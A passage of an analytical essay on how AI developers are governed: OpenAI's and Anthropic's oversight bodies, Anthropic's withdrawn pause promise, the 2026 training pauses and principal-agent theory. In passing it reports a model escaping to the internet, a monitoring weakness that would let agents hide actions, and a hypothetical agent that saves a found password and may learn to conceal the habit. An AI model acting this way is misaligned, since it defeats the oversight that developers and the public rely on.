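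A committee of part-time directors can use its veto well only if somebody tells it about the danger. OpenAI's Preparedness team used to assess whether new models could cause a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI broke up the team at the end of July 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement report to Jain. In both accounts, senior staff in different teams now divide the work.

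There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, because warnings sent to a separate risk team can go unread, and people who work beside the engineers may notice problems sooner. OpenAI also slowed the release of an earlier Astra model in August, after the reported break-up. But it had already dissolved the Superalignment team and another that prepared for very advanced AI, and earlier in 2026 it disbanded a seven-person group that promoted its mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Each reorganisation makes it harder for a director to know whom to ask. If the committee hears about every risk through one executive, it depends heavily on what that executive passes on, or on staff who write to it directly, as the researchers dismissed in October did.

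### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a PBC and later added a second safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It has places for five trustees who have no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms, and the trustees elect their own successors. Anthropic's board chose the first five in 2023:

- Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who still chairs the Trust
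- Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, a development charity
- Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research institute
- Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures, a charity
- Paul Christiano, who now serves on OpenAI's committee.

Later appointments include Richard Fontaine, who heads a think tank on national security, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court.

The Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. It has used this power to appoint directors, including Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent in 2024 and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. There appears to be no public record of the Trust removing a director or openly opposing management. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself. It would have to persuade the four directors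 to do so, or replace them.

Anthropic's original 2023 terms for the Trust let a large enough majority of shareholders change its powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes this as a failsafe that protects shareholders from the trustees. There is a good argument for a failsafe, since a few unelected people who choose their own successors could turn out to be foolish or corrupt, but that leaves open who should be able to use it.

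Anthropic's move to the stock market showed how its answer had changed. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, the company set out five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | Yes | One per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | Yes | None, unless the law requires them |
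| T | The Trust | No | Elects and removes the board's majority |
| F | The seven co-founders, jointly | No | 50.1% on general matters, including the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | A few special matters |

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. Employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, with larger pledges bringing more votes, which may favour people who care about more than money. But the founders include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, so managers whom the Trust is supposed to check can help overrule it.

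The founders' share of the votes far exceeds their financial stake. The Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists shareholdings for them that add up to roughly an eighth of the company, but together they hold 50.1% of the votes. Each founder has one vote on how to use that joint share, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, so four of them can usually direct it. Their control could last for decades. It begins to expire only once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, and it ends 450 days later, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The Trust would keep its seats after that, and ordinary shareholders would elect the other directors.

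Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's own safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI researcher, though Narasimhan runs a company that needs regulators' approval before it can sell a drug. Like Kolter's committee, they depend on specialists to tell them what a model can do.

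### What selling shares changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company and some existing shareholders sold $81.3 billion worth at $83 each, and trading opened at $111.50. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that some investors might pay less because of the company's public duties, as Jensen and Meckling's theory would predict. Anthropic had also warned buyers that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. Buyers still paid more than the $70 to $78 a share that Anthropic had first proposed, so they probably don't expect the mission to cost them much. They may believe that caution is good for business, or that Anthropic will rarely choose caution when it would be bad for business.

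New shareholders can't outvote the founders or the Trust, but they can put pressure on the company through the share price, which affects how much it can raise later and what employees' savings are worth. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, of which $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The $131.8 billion it held in September and the $79.4 billion it expected from the share sale would cover those 12 months about three times over. Anthropic could therefore afford to hold back one model for months, but paying the rest of its commitments would require years of strong sales, which may depend on releasing new models.

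On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The share structure makes business pressure easier to resist, since no group of outside investors can vote him out. It also means that keeping the promise depends mostly on what he and six colleagues want.

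OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares but appears not to have published a prospectus by early December 2026. American securities law would require the prospectus to describe the Foundation's powers and the risks they pose to investors, so the public might learn more about how the committee's veto works than OpenAI has chosen to explain so far.

### How Alphabet and Meta compare

Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta are ordinary companies whose charters name no public purpose. Their directors may still delay a dangerous product, because courts give boards wide latitude to decide what is good for shareholders in the long run. But directors have no duty to consider harm from a release if it falls only on outsiders and the company would never have to pay for it. According to the Wall Street Journal, Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure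 before Google ended the talks in 2021.

Founders hold most of the shareholder votes at Meta and Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta with roughly an eighth of the shares, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half the votes at Alphabet. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts Meta among the precedents for Anthropic's share structure. Investors could not overrule Zuckerberg if he stopped an AI model he thought unsafe, but no trust or foundation could prevent him from releasing one.

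| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta and Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the board's majority | The Foundation | The Trust | The founders |
| Their financial stake | About 26% in 2025 | None | Billions of dollars in shares |
| Can they resist outside investors? | Yes, unless the company urgently needs money | Yes, unless the company urgently needs money | Yes |
| Can they resist managers and staff? | On paper, but the board failed in 2023 | The founders and employees can overrule them | At Meta, the controlling founder is the chief executive |

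### Stopping a release that everyone else wants

Suppose a finished model would earn its developer $1 billion but cause $3 billion of expected harm to the public, and that managers, staff and investors all want to release it. At Meta or Alphabet, there would be nobody else to object. At Anthropic, the Trust could replace directors until four opposed the release, but if Mowshowitz reads the filing correctly, the founders and employees could then overrule the Trust. OpenAI has the strongest arrangement on paper, because Kolter's committee can order a halt even if managers and staff disagree.

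Even if the committee halted the release, the staff could leave for a rival that was willing to release a similar model, because California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. If there was an 80% chance of that, a halt would prevent only a fifth of the expected harm, or $600 million, and would cost the company at least $1 billion. Even directors who valued the public's losses as much as the company's would then allow the release. They should stop it only if the chance was below two in three.

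In 2023 Microsoft's offer made that chance very high. A law forbidding every developer from releasing such a model would bring it close to zero, because the staff would have nowhere to take their work. Regulation can therefore make a company's own safeguards more effective, so a board that wants to be able to refuse has a reason to support regulation.

Unanimous staff opposition is the hardest case for the board, but perhaps not the most likely one. In July 2026, nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. If OpenAI's committee blocked a dangerous model now and published enough evidence to show why, many employees might support it. The formal right to decide matters much more in a divided company, because the losing side can't be sure that anyone else will quit with them.

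Defenders of these structures can also argue that they work without dramatic vetoes. A chief executive who knows that a committee could block a launch may order better tests to avoid that outcome. The Trust's appointees to the board may ask about risks that investors' directors would ignore. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected the Trust to stay out of daily business and concentrate on extreme events, so its designers would hope to see few interventions. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and each company gave up something valuable without a public fight among its directors.

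This may well be true, but an ineffective committee would leave the same quiet record. Outsiders can't tell whether managers behaved well because they feared a veto, worried about lawsuits, or wanted to. Kolter's committee could make its record more informative without revealing secrets by reporting each year how many releases it reviewed, how many it delayed or changed, and whether management ever went ahead before a review was finished.

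## Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

The people who control a developer usually have to decide whether to stop a model when the company has already spent the money and customers are waiting. In September 2023, Anthropic tried to make part of that decision in advance by promising in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew the promise in February 2026.

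### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's safety levels for handling dangerous germs. It placed its own models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of someone using it to cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone. Anthropic listed the security it would need before training an ASL-3 model and the tests required before releasing one. If it couldn't meet these conditions in time, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

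Anthropic also explained how a pause would start and end. Staff would test for dangerous abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in method. If a test raised an alarm before the next level's security was ready, they would stop training and investigate. If they found the model close to the next level, they would not resume until that security was in place. If the model had already passed that level, they would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

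Anthropic's policy allowed the company to change its commitments in two ways. Its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company might loosen its limits after consulting governments in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI in a way likely to cause a catastrophe. Ordinary competition did not count as an emergency. In a footnote, Anthropic refused to consider rivals' language models when judging how much risk its own added, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom".

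Anthropic soon began amending its policy. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that they need not protect against sophisticated insiders. Few outsiders could judge the technical reasons Anthropic gave for these changes. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still began with the central public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

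### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

| | 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic stops training or delays release | Anthropic delays only in certain situations that depend on its rivals |
| Safeguards for more capable models | Specific requirements, which Anthropic must meet | A strong argument that the risk is low, which Anthropic recommends to the whole industry |
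| Plans for better safeguards | Commitments | A public "Roadmap" of goals that are not hard commitments |
| Regular reporting | Test results, where possible | A risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |
| Who can amend the policy | The board, after consulting the Trust | The same |

Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. But that promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei saying that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Anthropic will therefore seldom have such a lead. It also promises a delay if every competitor at that level has strong safeguards and its own are weaker, but concedes that it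 will often lack the information to tell whether this is so.

In other situations, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a model's benefits justify its risks. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must approve. Anthropic has to publish its reasoning and admit when it considers a risk high. This narrows the information gap between the company and the public, but the company still makes the decision.

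In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. The federal government had done little about AI safety. One company might also be unable to provide some safeguards for very capable models, such as security that could stop the best-equipped state hackers. In the policy itself, Anthropic added that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

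Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the revision in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast", but said that it had always been able to revise its commitments and had always warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar ones. He is right that Anthropic could amend its policy, but the emergency clause of 2023 concerned an imminent global catastrophe, which is much narrower than competition from less careful companies. Anthropic had also encouraged people to take the promise seriously, calling the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government.

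### Why the promise was easy to withdraw

Self-binding works only if those who make a commitment would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. In the story behind Karnofsky's phrase, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he asks for release, whereas Anthropic kept the power to release itself from its promise to pause.

Suppose a pause would cost a developer $2 billion, breaking its promise to pause would cost $3 billion in lost trust, and amending the policy first would cost $300 million in bad publicity. The developer will amend the policy. Its promise therefore holds only for pauses that cost less than $300 million, which are the ones it would be most likely to make without a promise.

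The promise still had some effect. Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to build better filters against biological and chemical weapons, and says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. Amending a policy may also harm a company in ways that are hard to see. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals often copied the practice once they heard this. If he is right, Anthropic should lose some recruits when it abandons such a practice.

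Without any new law, Anthropic could make its policy harder to amend. At present, it only has to publish a new version by the day that version takes effect. It could give a year's notice before weakening a commitment, and let the Trust veto changes that the board now only consults it about. In April 2026, it gave the Trust more say over outside reviews, according to its amendment log (Anthropic, 2026). That month it also clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it.

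### Two developers that would rather both pause

A small table can show Anthropic's argument about rivals, using invented profits in billions of dollars. A joint pause is the most profitable outcome because it reduces the risk of a disaster that would ruin both companies.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns 0, B earns 4 |
| **A continues** | A earns 4, B earns 0 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

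If A expects B to continue, A will continue too, because 2 is better than 0. If A is sure that B will pause, A prefers to pause, because 5 is better than 4. When A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, pausing earns 5*p* on average and continuing earns 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so pausing is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. Both companies can therefore continue even though each would prefer that both pause, and reliable information about each other might be enough to change that.

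Information alone would not be enough to make both companies pause if overtaking a paused rival were worth $7 billion instead of $4 billion. Each company would then continue regardless of what it expected the other to do, and each would end up with $2 billion instead of the $5 billion it would get if both paused. A penalty of more than $2 billion for continuing would make each prefer to pause.

The remaining promises in version 3.0 suit the milder case, since Anthropic would match rivals that could show they were being careful. But if every developer waits for strong evidence about all the others, none will act first. The table also leaves out the harm to everyone else, so even two companies willing to continue might be wrong to do so. It barely covers short pauses, which set a developer back much less than falling behind for good, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic paused unilaterally.

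### The pauses of 2026

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources into safety work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on its largest planned run. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments. In September, OpenAI paused training again and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

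| Restraint | What preceded it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pauses | The Hugging Face break-in | Over by 28 August |
| Anthropic's summer pause of riskier training | Its disclosure of three break-ins | Lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI's September pause | A model's escape to the internet | Ended on 1 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | No release appears to have been announced |
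| Anthropic's delay of its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | In force until at least January |

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI was speeding up its own development faster than safety research could keep up, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown existing safeguards to be inadequate. He proposed embedded evaluators, limits on the pace of development, agreed between democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours. Amodei still opposes stopping development altogether, because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits.

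On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. He said the delay could last longer if safety work was not far enough along by then (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and says it has fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems.

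The companies gave something up when they made these decisions, so the decisions are better evidence of caution than a policy document. They also weaken Anthropic's argument for withdrawing its promise. A lone developer might lose its influence by stopping for a year, but Anthropic evidently thinks it can stop for six weeks without losing it, so it could have promised pauses of that length in February.

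Most of the pauses followed incidents that had already drawn attention, when continuing would have brought more criticism and perhaps lawsuits. The public can learn less from them about what a developer would do if only its own staff knew of a danger. Anthropic's November delay may be an exception, though the evidence that it was a sacrifice is mixed. Amodei called the delays costly, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after his announcement. Investors may have thought that caution would prevent an expensive accident, or that the company would lose little by waiting.

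The developers could also end the pauses when they liked. OpenAI restarted training after 11 days. Before restarting, it sent teams of AI agents to try to break out of its test environments and repaired the flaws they found. Some of those flaws had let agents reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not tell the public that the pause was over until 23 October, 22 days after training restarted. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found during a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*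 (2026).

### What could make a promise binding

Outside verification would stop a developer from secretly ending a pause. An embedded evaluator could confirm each week that a training run had not restarted, and rivals would learn this along with the public. In the milder version of the table, that might be enough to keep both developers from continuing. But verification can't stop a developer from openly changing its mind, so a penalty is also needed when the temptation to continue is larger.

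A contract could impose the penalty. A developer might deposit $3 billion with a trustee, who would give the money to charity if the developer began a training run above an agreed size without an evaluator's certificate. The conditions would have to be facts a court could check, because honest experts could disagree about whether safeguards were "adequate". American courts often refuse to enforce contractual penalties far above the other side's likely loss, so the contract would need careful drafting. Few companies would sign one unless their rivals did too.

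A statute can bind all frontier developers. SB 53 already holds large developers to their published safety frameworks, but its maximum fine is $1 million, and the penalty needed in the harder version of the table is $2 billion. Anthropic addresses such laws in separate compliance documents, so the statute may not cover a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy. A higher fine would help only if the law also set minimum safety requirements that developers could not amend.

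Amodei now wants Congress to do something like this. In June, he suggested letting regulators block a dangerous model's release. His November proposal would also let them block its training or its use inside the company. He also suggests making developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. We would expect this difference from the table, because a company loses much less by waiting a long time if its rivals must wait too.

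The political scientist Dave Karpf doubts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, should have much influence over the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown can protect a leading company's position even if its chief executive is sincere, but that doesn't show that the pace of development is safe.

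Rivals could also agree to pause together, but competition law makes that risky. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a court might treat a joint pause as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Amodei therefore asked for a narrow waiver. Within about a week of his essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI down. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Those statements might have reassured each company that the others would pause, but lawyers will now advise companies against making them.

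There is good reason for antitrust scrutiny of a joint pause, because companies that wanted to save money and keep out competitors could also agree to delay new models and call it safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. PYMNTS reports in *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* that lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies fear it would strengthen the largest developers. If Congress grants a waiver, it could limit the talks to safety conditions, bar discussion of prices and customers, require officials to attend, and publish whatever the companies agree.

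A legal limit on pace would avoid most of this difficulty, because developers would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes Amodei writing in September that regulation was the most effective method, since it covers companies that won't cooperate. An American law would still leave foreign developers free to continue. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind, which leaves room for a six-week delay but much less for a year-long one.

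## Whether the public and developers are principal and agent

When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, nobody outside the company could hold it to that promise. The public had no contract with the company, had no vote on the policy and could not dismiss anyone. Economists built agency theory around people who hire someone and agree on terms. The public did neither, so it may be a bystander that AI developers sometimes harm rather than their principal.

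### The public as a bystander

American courts often take their definition of agency from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law that *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes. Under this definition, agency arises when one person agrees that another will act on her behalf and under her control, and the other consents. The relationship between the public and OpenAI doesn't fit. ChatGPT's users accept terms of service, but OpenAI writes those terms, which make the users customers rather than principals. People who never use ChatGPT haven't accepted even those terms.

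Treating the public as a legal principal would also have absurd results. An agent's contracts can bind the principal, and Rasmusen (2004) examines when they should do so even if she would immediately want to disavow them. If the public were Anthropic's legal principal, it could have to pay for the $895 billion of purchases and leases that the company has agreed to.

On this view, the public is like a town downstream from a chemical plant. The plant works for its owners and customers and doesn't have to care about the town or take orders from it, but the town suffers a side effect. Economists call this an externality, a harm that falls on people outside the deal. Arrow (1969) complained in *The Organization of Economic Activity* that he could find no clear general definition of the term. The usual remedies are a tax on the harm, liability for it, or a ban if it is too great.

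An agent owes more than this. It has a duty of loyalty, which means putting the principal's interests before its own in the matters it handles for her. It must also tell her what she would want to know about those matters and follow her lawful instructions.

### A worrying test result that harms nobody

Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent that will manage companies' email. In 4 of 1,000 trial runs, the agent finds a password in a message and saves a copy where it could use it later. Engineers retrain the model until this stops happening, but they can't tell whether they have removed the habit or taught the model to hide it. The developer estimates a 1% chance that the habit will cause $500 million of harm, so the expected harm is $5 million. Publishing the result would delay the release by a month and cost $30 million in profit. The developer releases the model without publishing the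 result, and no harm ever results.

If the public is a bystander, it has no claim for damages, because nobody was hurt. The developer still imposed a risk, so a well-designed tax would have charged it $5 million in advance. Once it had paid, it could release the model and say nothing. The government could set the right tax only if it knew about the test, so even this view supports some duty to report. But the report would be used to set the tax, and officials would not have to publish it.

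If the public is the principal, the developer did wrong when it chose to keep quiet, whatever happened later, because it held back a fact its principal would have wanted for its own gain. The law on fiduciaries (agents, trustees and others who must act for someone else) can make a disloyal agent hand over its profit even when the principal has lost nothing.

| | The public is a bystander | The public is the principal |
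|---|---|---|
| Was the silence wrong? | Not if the developer paid for the risk | Yes |
| Who should have heard about the test? | An official who sets the tax or the rules | The public, or someone acting for it |
| What should the developer pay? | $5 million in tax, and no damages | Up to the $30 million it gained |
| Could the public have stopped the release? | Only if the expected harm outweighed the benefits | Yes, by telling the developer to wait |

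California's SB 53 falls between these two views. It makes developers report some kinds of deception by a model even if nobody is hurt, as an agent would have to. But it doesn't require loyalty or let the public give developers instructions. It probably wouldn't cover this test, because $500 million is below its threshold for a catastrophe.

### What the economic theory needs

Economists use the word "agent" much more broadly than lawyers do. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, describes an agent as someone who chooses an action that affects both himself and another person, the principal. The problem becomes interesting when the outcome is uncertain and the two have unequal information. In a car accident, for example, the injured person can't easily observe how carefully the other driver drove, so Arrow treats the driver as the agent and the injured person as the principal, though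 he admits this usage may seem odd. In pollution control, he says, society may be the principal and the polluter its agent.

This answers much of the objection. An AI developer affects the public's welfare and knows far more than the public about what it is doing. Arrow adds that, at least in the simplest cases, the principal also sets the rules that determine the agent's payoff. The public can set those rules only through legislators and courts, which is slow. But *Agency Theory* (Eisenhardt, 1989), a review of the field, includes regulation among the subjects the theory covers.

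The two views also use largely the same mathematics. In the careful-testing example, a developer skips $40 million of testing because the developer would pay for none of the harm. The fine needed to make it test is the same whether the victims are its principals or strangers. Steven Shavell, who analysed companies too poor to pay for the harm they cause, also wrote one of the early papers on principals and agents.

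But Arrow's definition is so broad that it can't justify an agent's special duties. The driver owes the pedestrian care, but he doesn't have to report his near misses to her or drive where she tells him. According to *Origin of the Theory of Agency*, the early economic version of the theory removed the context that makes up an agency relationship and kept only its effects on incentives, constraints and risk. Economists can therefore use the theory to predict that a developer will hide bad test results and to estimate what would stop it, but a duty of loyalty needs another basis.

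### What developers have promised

The developers' own words are one possible basis for treating them as the public's agents. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Anthropic's stated purpose as a public benefit corporation is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. These companies volunteered to act on the public's behalf, which helped them raise money, hire staff and win the trust of officials. Their statements may create obligations even if they were meant as advertising, just as someone who advertises himself as a doctor has to meet a doctor's standards.

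The public still can't give these companies orders, so in that respect it is more like the beneficiary of a trust. A trustee manages property for people who may never have hired him, usually can't dismiss him at will, and may not have been born yet. He owes them loyalty anyway, because he accepted the role. When the beneficiary is the public at large, as with a charity, an attorney general usually enforces the duty. Two attorneys general can similarly hold OpenAI to the terms of its 2025 conversion, whereas only shareholders can enforce the ordinary duties of a public benefit corporation.

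Another basis for treating the public as a principal comes from *Stakeholder-Agency Theory* (Hill and Jones, 1992), which extends agency theory from shareholders to everyone with a stake in a company, and to the institutions that police the contracts between managers and these groups. Many of these contracts are unwritten. Taxpayers, for example, provide roads, courts and schools, and expect companies to behave decently in return. The public has also supplied AI developers with training data. LaCroix points out that companies trained today's generative models on huge amounts of copyrighted and personal material, often without consent or payment. However, it is hard to find an agreement in an exchange that one side didn't know it was making, so this complaint supports a claim for payment better than a claim to the developers' loyalty.

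Promises are a better basis, but if they were the only one, Meta would owe the public less than Anthropic does because it has promised less. Companies would then have a reason to promise nothing. A law could impose the same duties on every frontier developer, including a duty to report test results like the one in the example. Legislators would only have to decide that developers know too much, and matter too much, for the public to treat them like ordinary sellers, without having to prove that the public had hired them.

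### A principal that disagrees with itself

An agent needs to know what its principal wants, and the public has no single will. LaCroix argues that if "human values" means the preferences everyone shares, there are effectively none. Values that everyone does accept, such as fairness, are too vague to train a model on. Those who claim to speak for the public can also disagree sharply, as the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed.

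Shareholders, like the public, disagree about what they want. Some want dividends now, some want growth, and some own shares in a competitor. They deal with this by voting, and nobody concludes from their disagreement that managers have no principal. Elections do the same for the public, though much less precisely.

Public disagreement also weakens a developer's duty to obey much more than its duty to report. A developer can't obey contradictory instructions about whether its model should discuss suicide with a distressed user, but people on both sides of that question would want to know how often the model gives dangerous answers. There are exceptions, such as results that would help someone build a weapon, but the developer could report those to an official in confidence.

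### Selfish agents and loyal stewards

The sociologist Charles Perrow called agency theory "dangerous" in 1986 and complained that its theorists rarely try to explain actual events. According to Eisenhardt, he also thought it one-sided, because it focuses on workers who cheat their employers and neglects employers who exploit their workers. The complaint of one-sidedness applies to AI as well, since Judge Lin found that the government, supposedly acting for the public, had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it.

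Eisenhardt answers the complaint about selfishness by arguing that agency theory does not depend on it. The usual assumption is only that the two sides' goals partly conflict, and where they don't, the remaining problem is how to share risk. Bosse and Phillips (2014), in *Agency theory and bounded self-interest*, keep the theory but add that people reciprocate fair treatment and retaliate against unfair treatment. They advise boards to win a chief executive's goodwill rather than concentrate on limiting selfish behaviour.

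Davis, Schoorman and Donaldson argued in 1997 that some managers are stewards, who find more satisfaction in serving the organisation than in serving themselves. A steward becomes frustrated and may work less well if the owners treat him as a likely cheat, but a selfish manager will take advantage of owners who trust him. Each side therefore has to guess what the other is like.

The careful-testing example shows why that guess matters. An unwatched selfish developer costs the public $40 million, and inspections that secure careful testing cost $10 million. A steward would test carefully without them. If the chance that the developer is a steward is *s*, inspection is worthwhile when (1 − *s*) × $40 million is more than $10 million, or when *s* is below 75%. If inspecting a steward also cost $20 million in lost goodwill, the threshold would fall to 50%. But if carelessness cost the public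 $400 million, then even with that loss of goodwill, the public should inspect unless it was at least about 93% sure that the developer was a steward.

Some people at AI companies probably are stewards. Kokotajlo, for example, put nearly $2 million at risk to be free to speak. But a selfish company would also claim to serve the public's interests, so the public can seldom be 93% sure. Inspectors could do less damage to goodwill by treating developers as professionals who have to show their work, as surgeons and pilots do.

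### Agents that change what their principals want

Agency theorists usually take the principal's wishes as given and judge how well the agent fulfills them. But AI developers can influence what the public wants. Their executives fund election campaigns, their lobbyists help weaken bills, and hundreds of millions of people converse with their models.

Other agents also influence their principals to some extent. Doctors influence what their patients want, and chief executives influence who sits on the board that supervises them. An economist could treat such influence as another hidden action to monitor and limit. This approach works fairly well for lobbying, since legislators can require companies to disclose it and voters can take it into account.

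Principal-agent theory works less well when a model changes what its users want. Suppose someone who valued her friends spends six months confiding in GPT-4o and comes to prefer it to them. OpenAI served her badly if judged by her earlier wishes, but if judged by her present ones, it serves her well and would hurt her by retiring the model. The agency cost therefore depends on which wishes one uses, and the theory gives no basis for choosing. One reasonable test is whether she would endorse the change if she knew how it had come about, including what the developer earned from it. She could apply this test only if the developer had to reveal what it had trained the model to do.

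### Discretion without orders

People sometimes want an agent that will refuse their instructions. In *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001), the political scientist Giandomenico Majone distinguished two reasons for delegating a decision. A government that wants to save effort or use an expert's knowledge needs an obedient agent, but one that wants to make a promise credible needs someone it can't control. Voters trust an independent central bank to keep inflation down because ministers can't order it to cut interest rates before an election. Majone compared such bodies to trustees. Judges are independent for similar reasons.

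A developer's refusal can be valuable in the same way. If the public wants limits on surveillance to last even when the government of the day wants to remove them, an AI company that obeys the government is poorly suited to preserving them. Anthropic seems to have acted more like a trustee than an agent when it refused to drop its limits for the Pentagon.

But governments choose their central bankers and judges, give them a mandate, and make them explain their decisions. Trustees generally can't profit from their position beyond an agreed fee. Nobody outside Anthropic chose Amodei, and he and his co-founders own roughly an eighth of the company. Majone's argument supports independence for people who have no stake in the result. The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial interest in the company, fit that description better than its executives do.

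### Information fiduciaries

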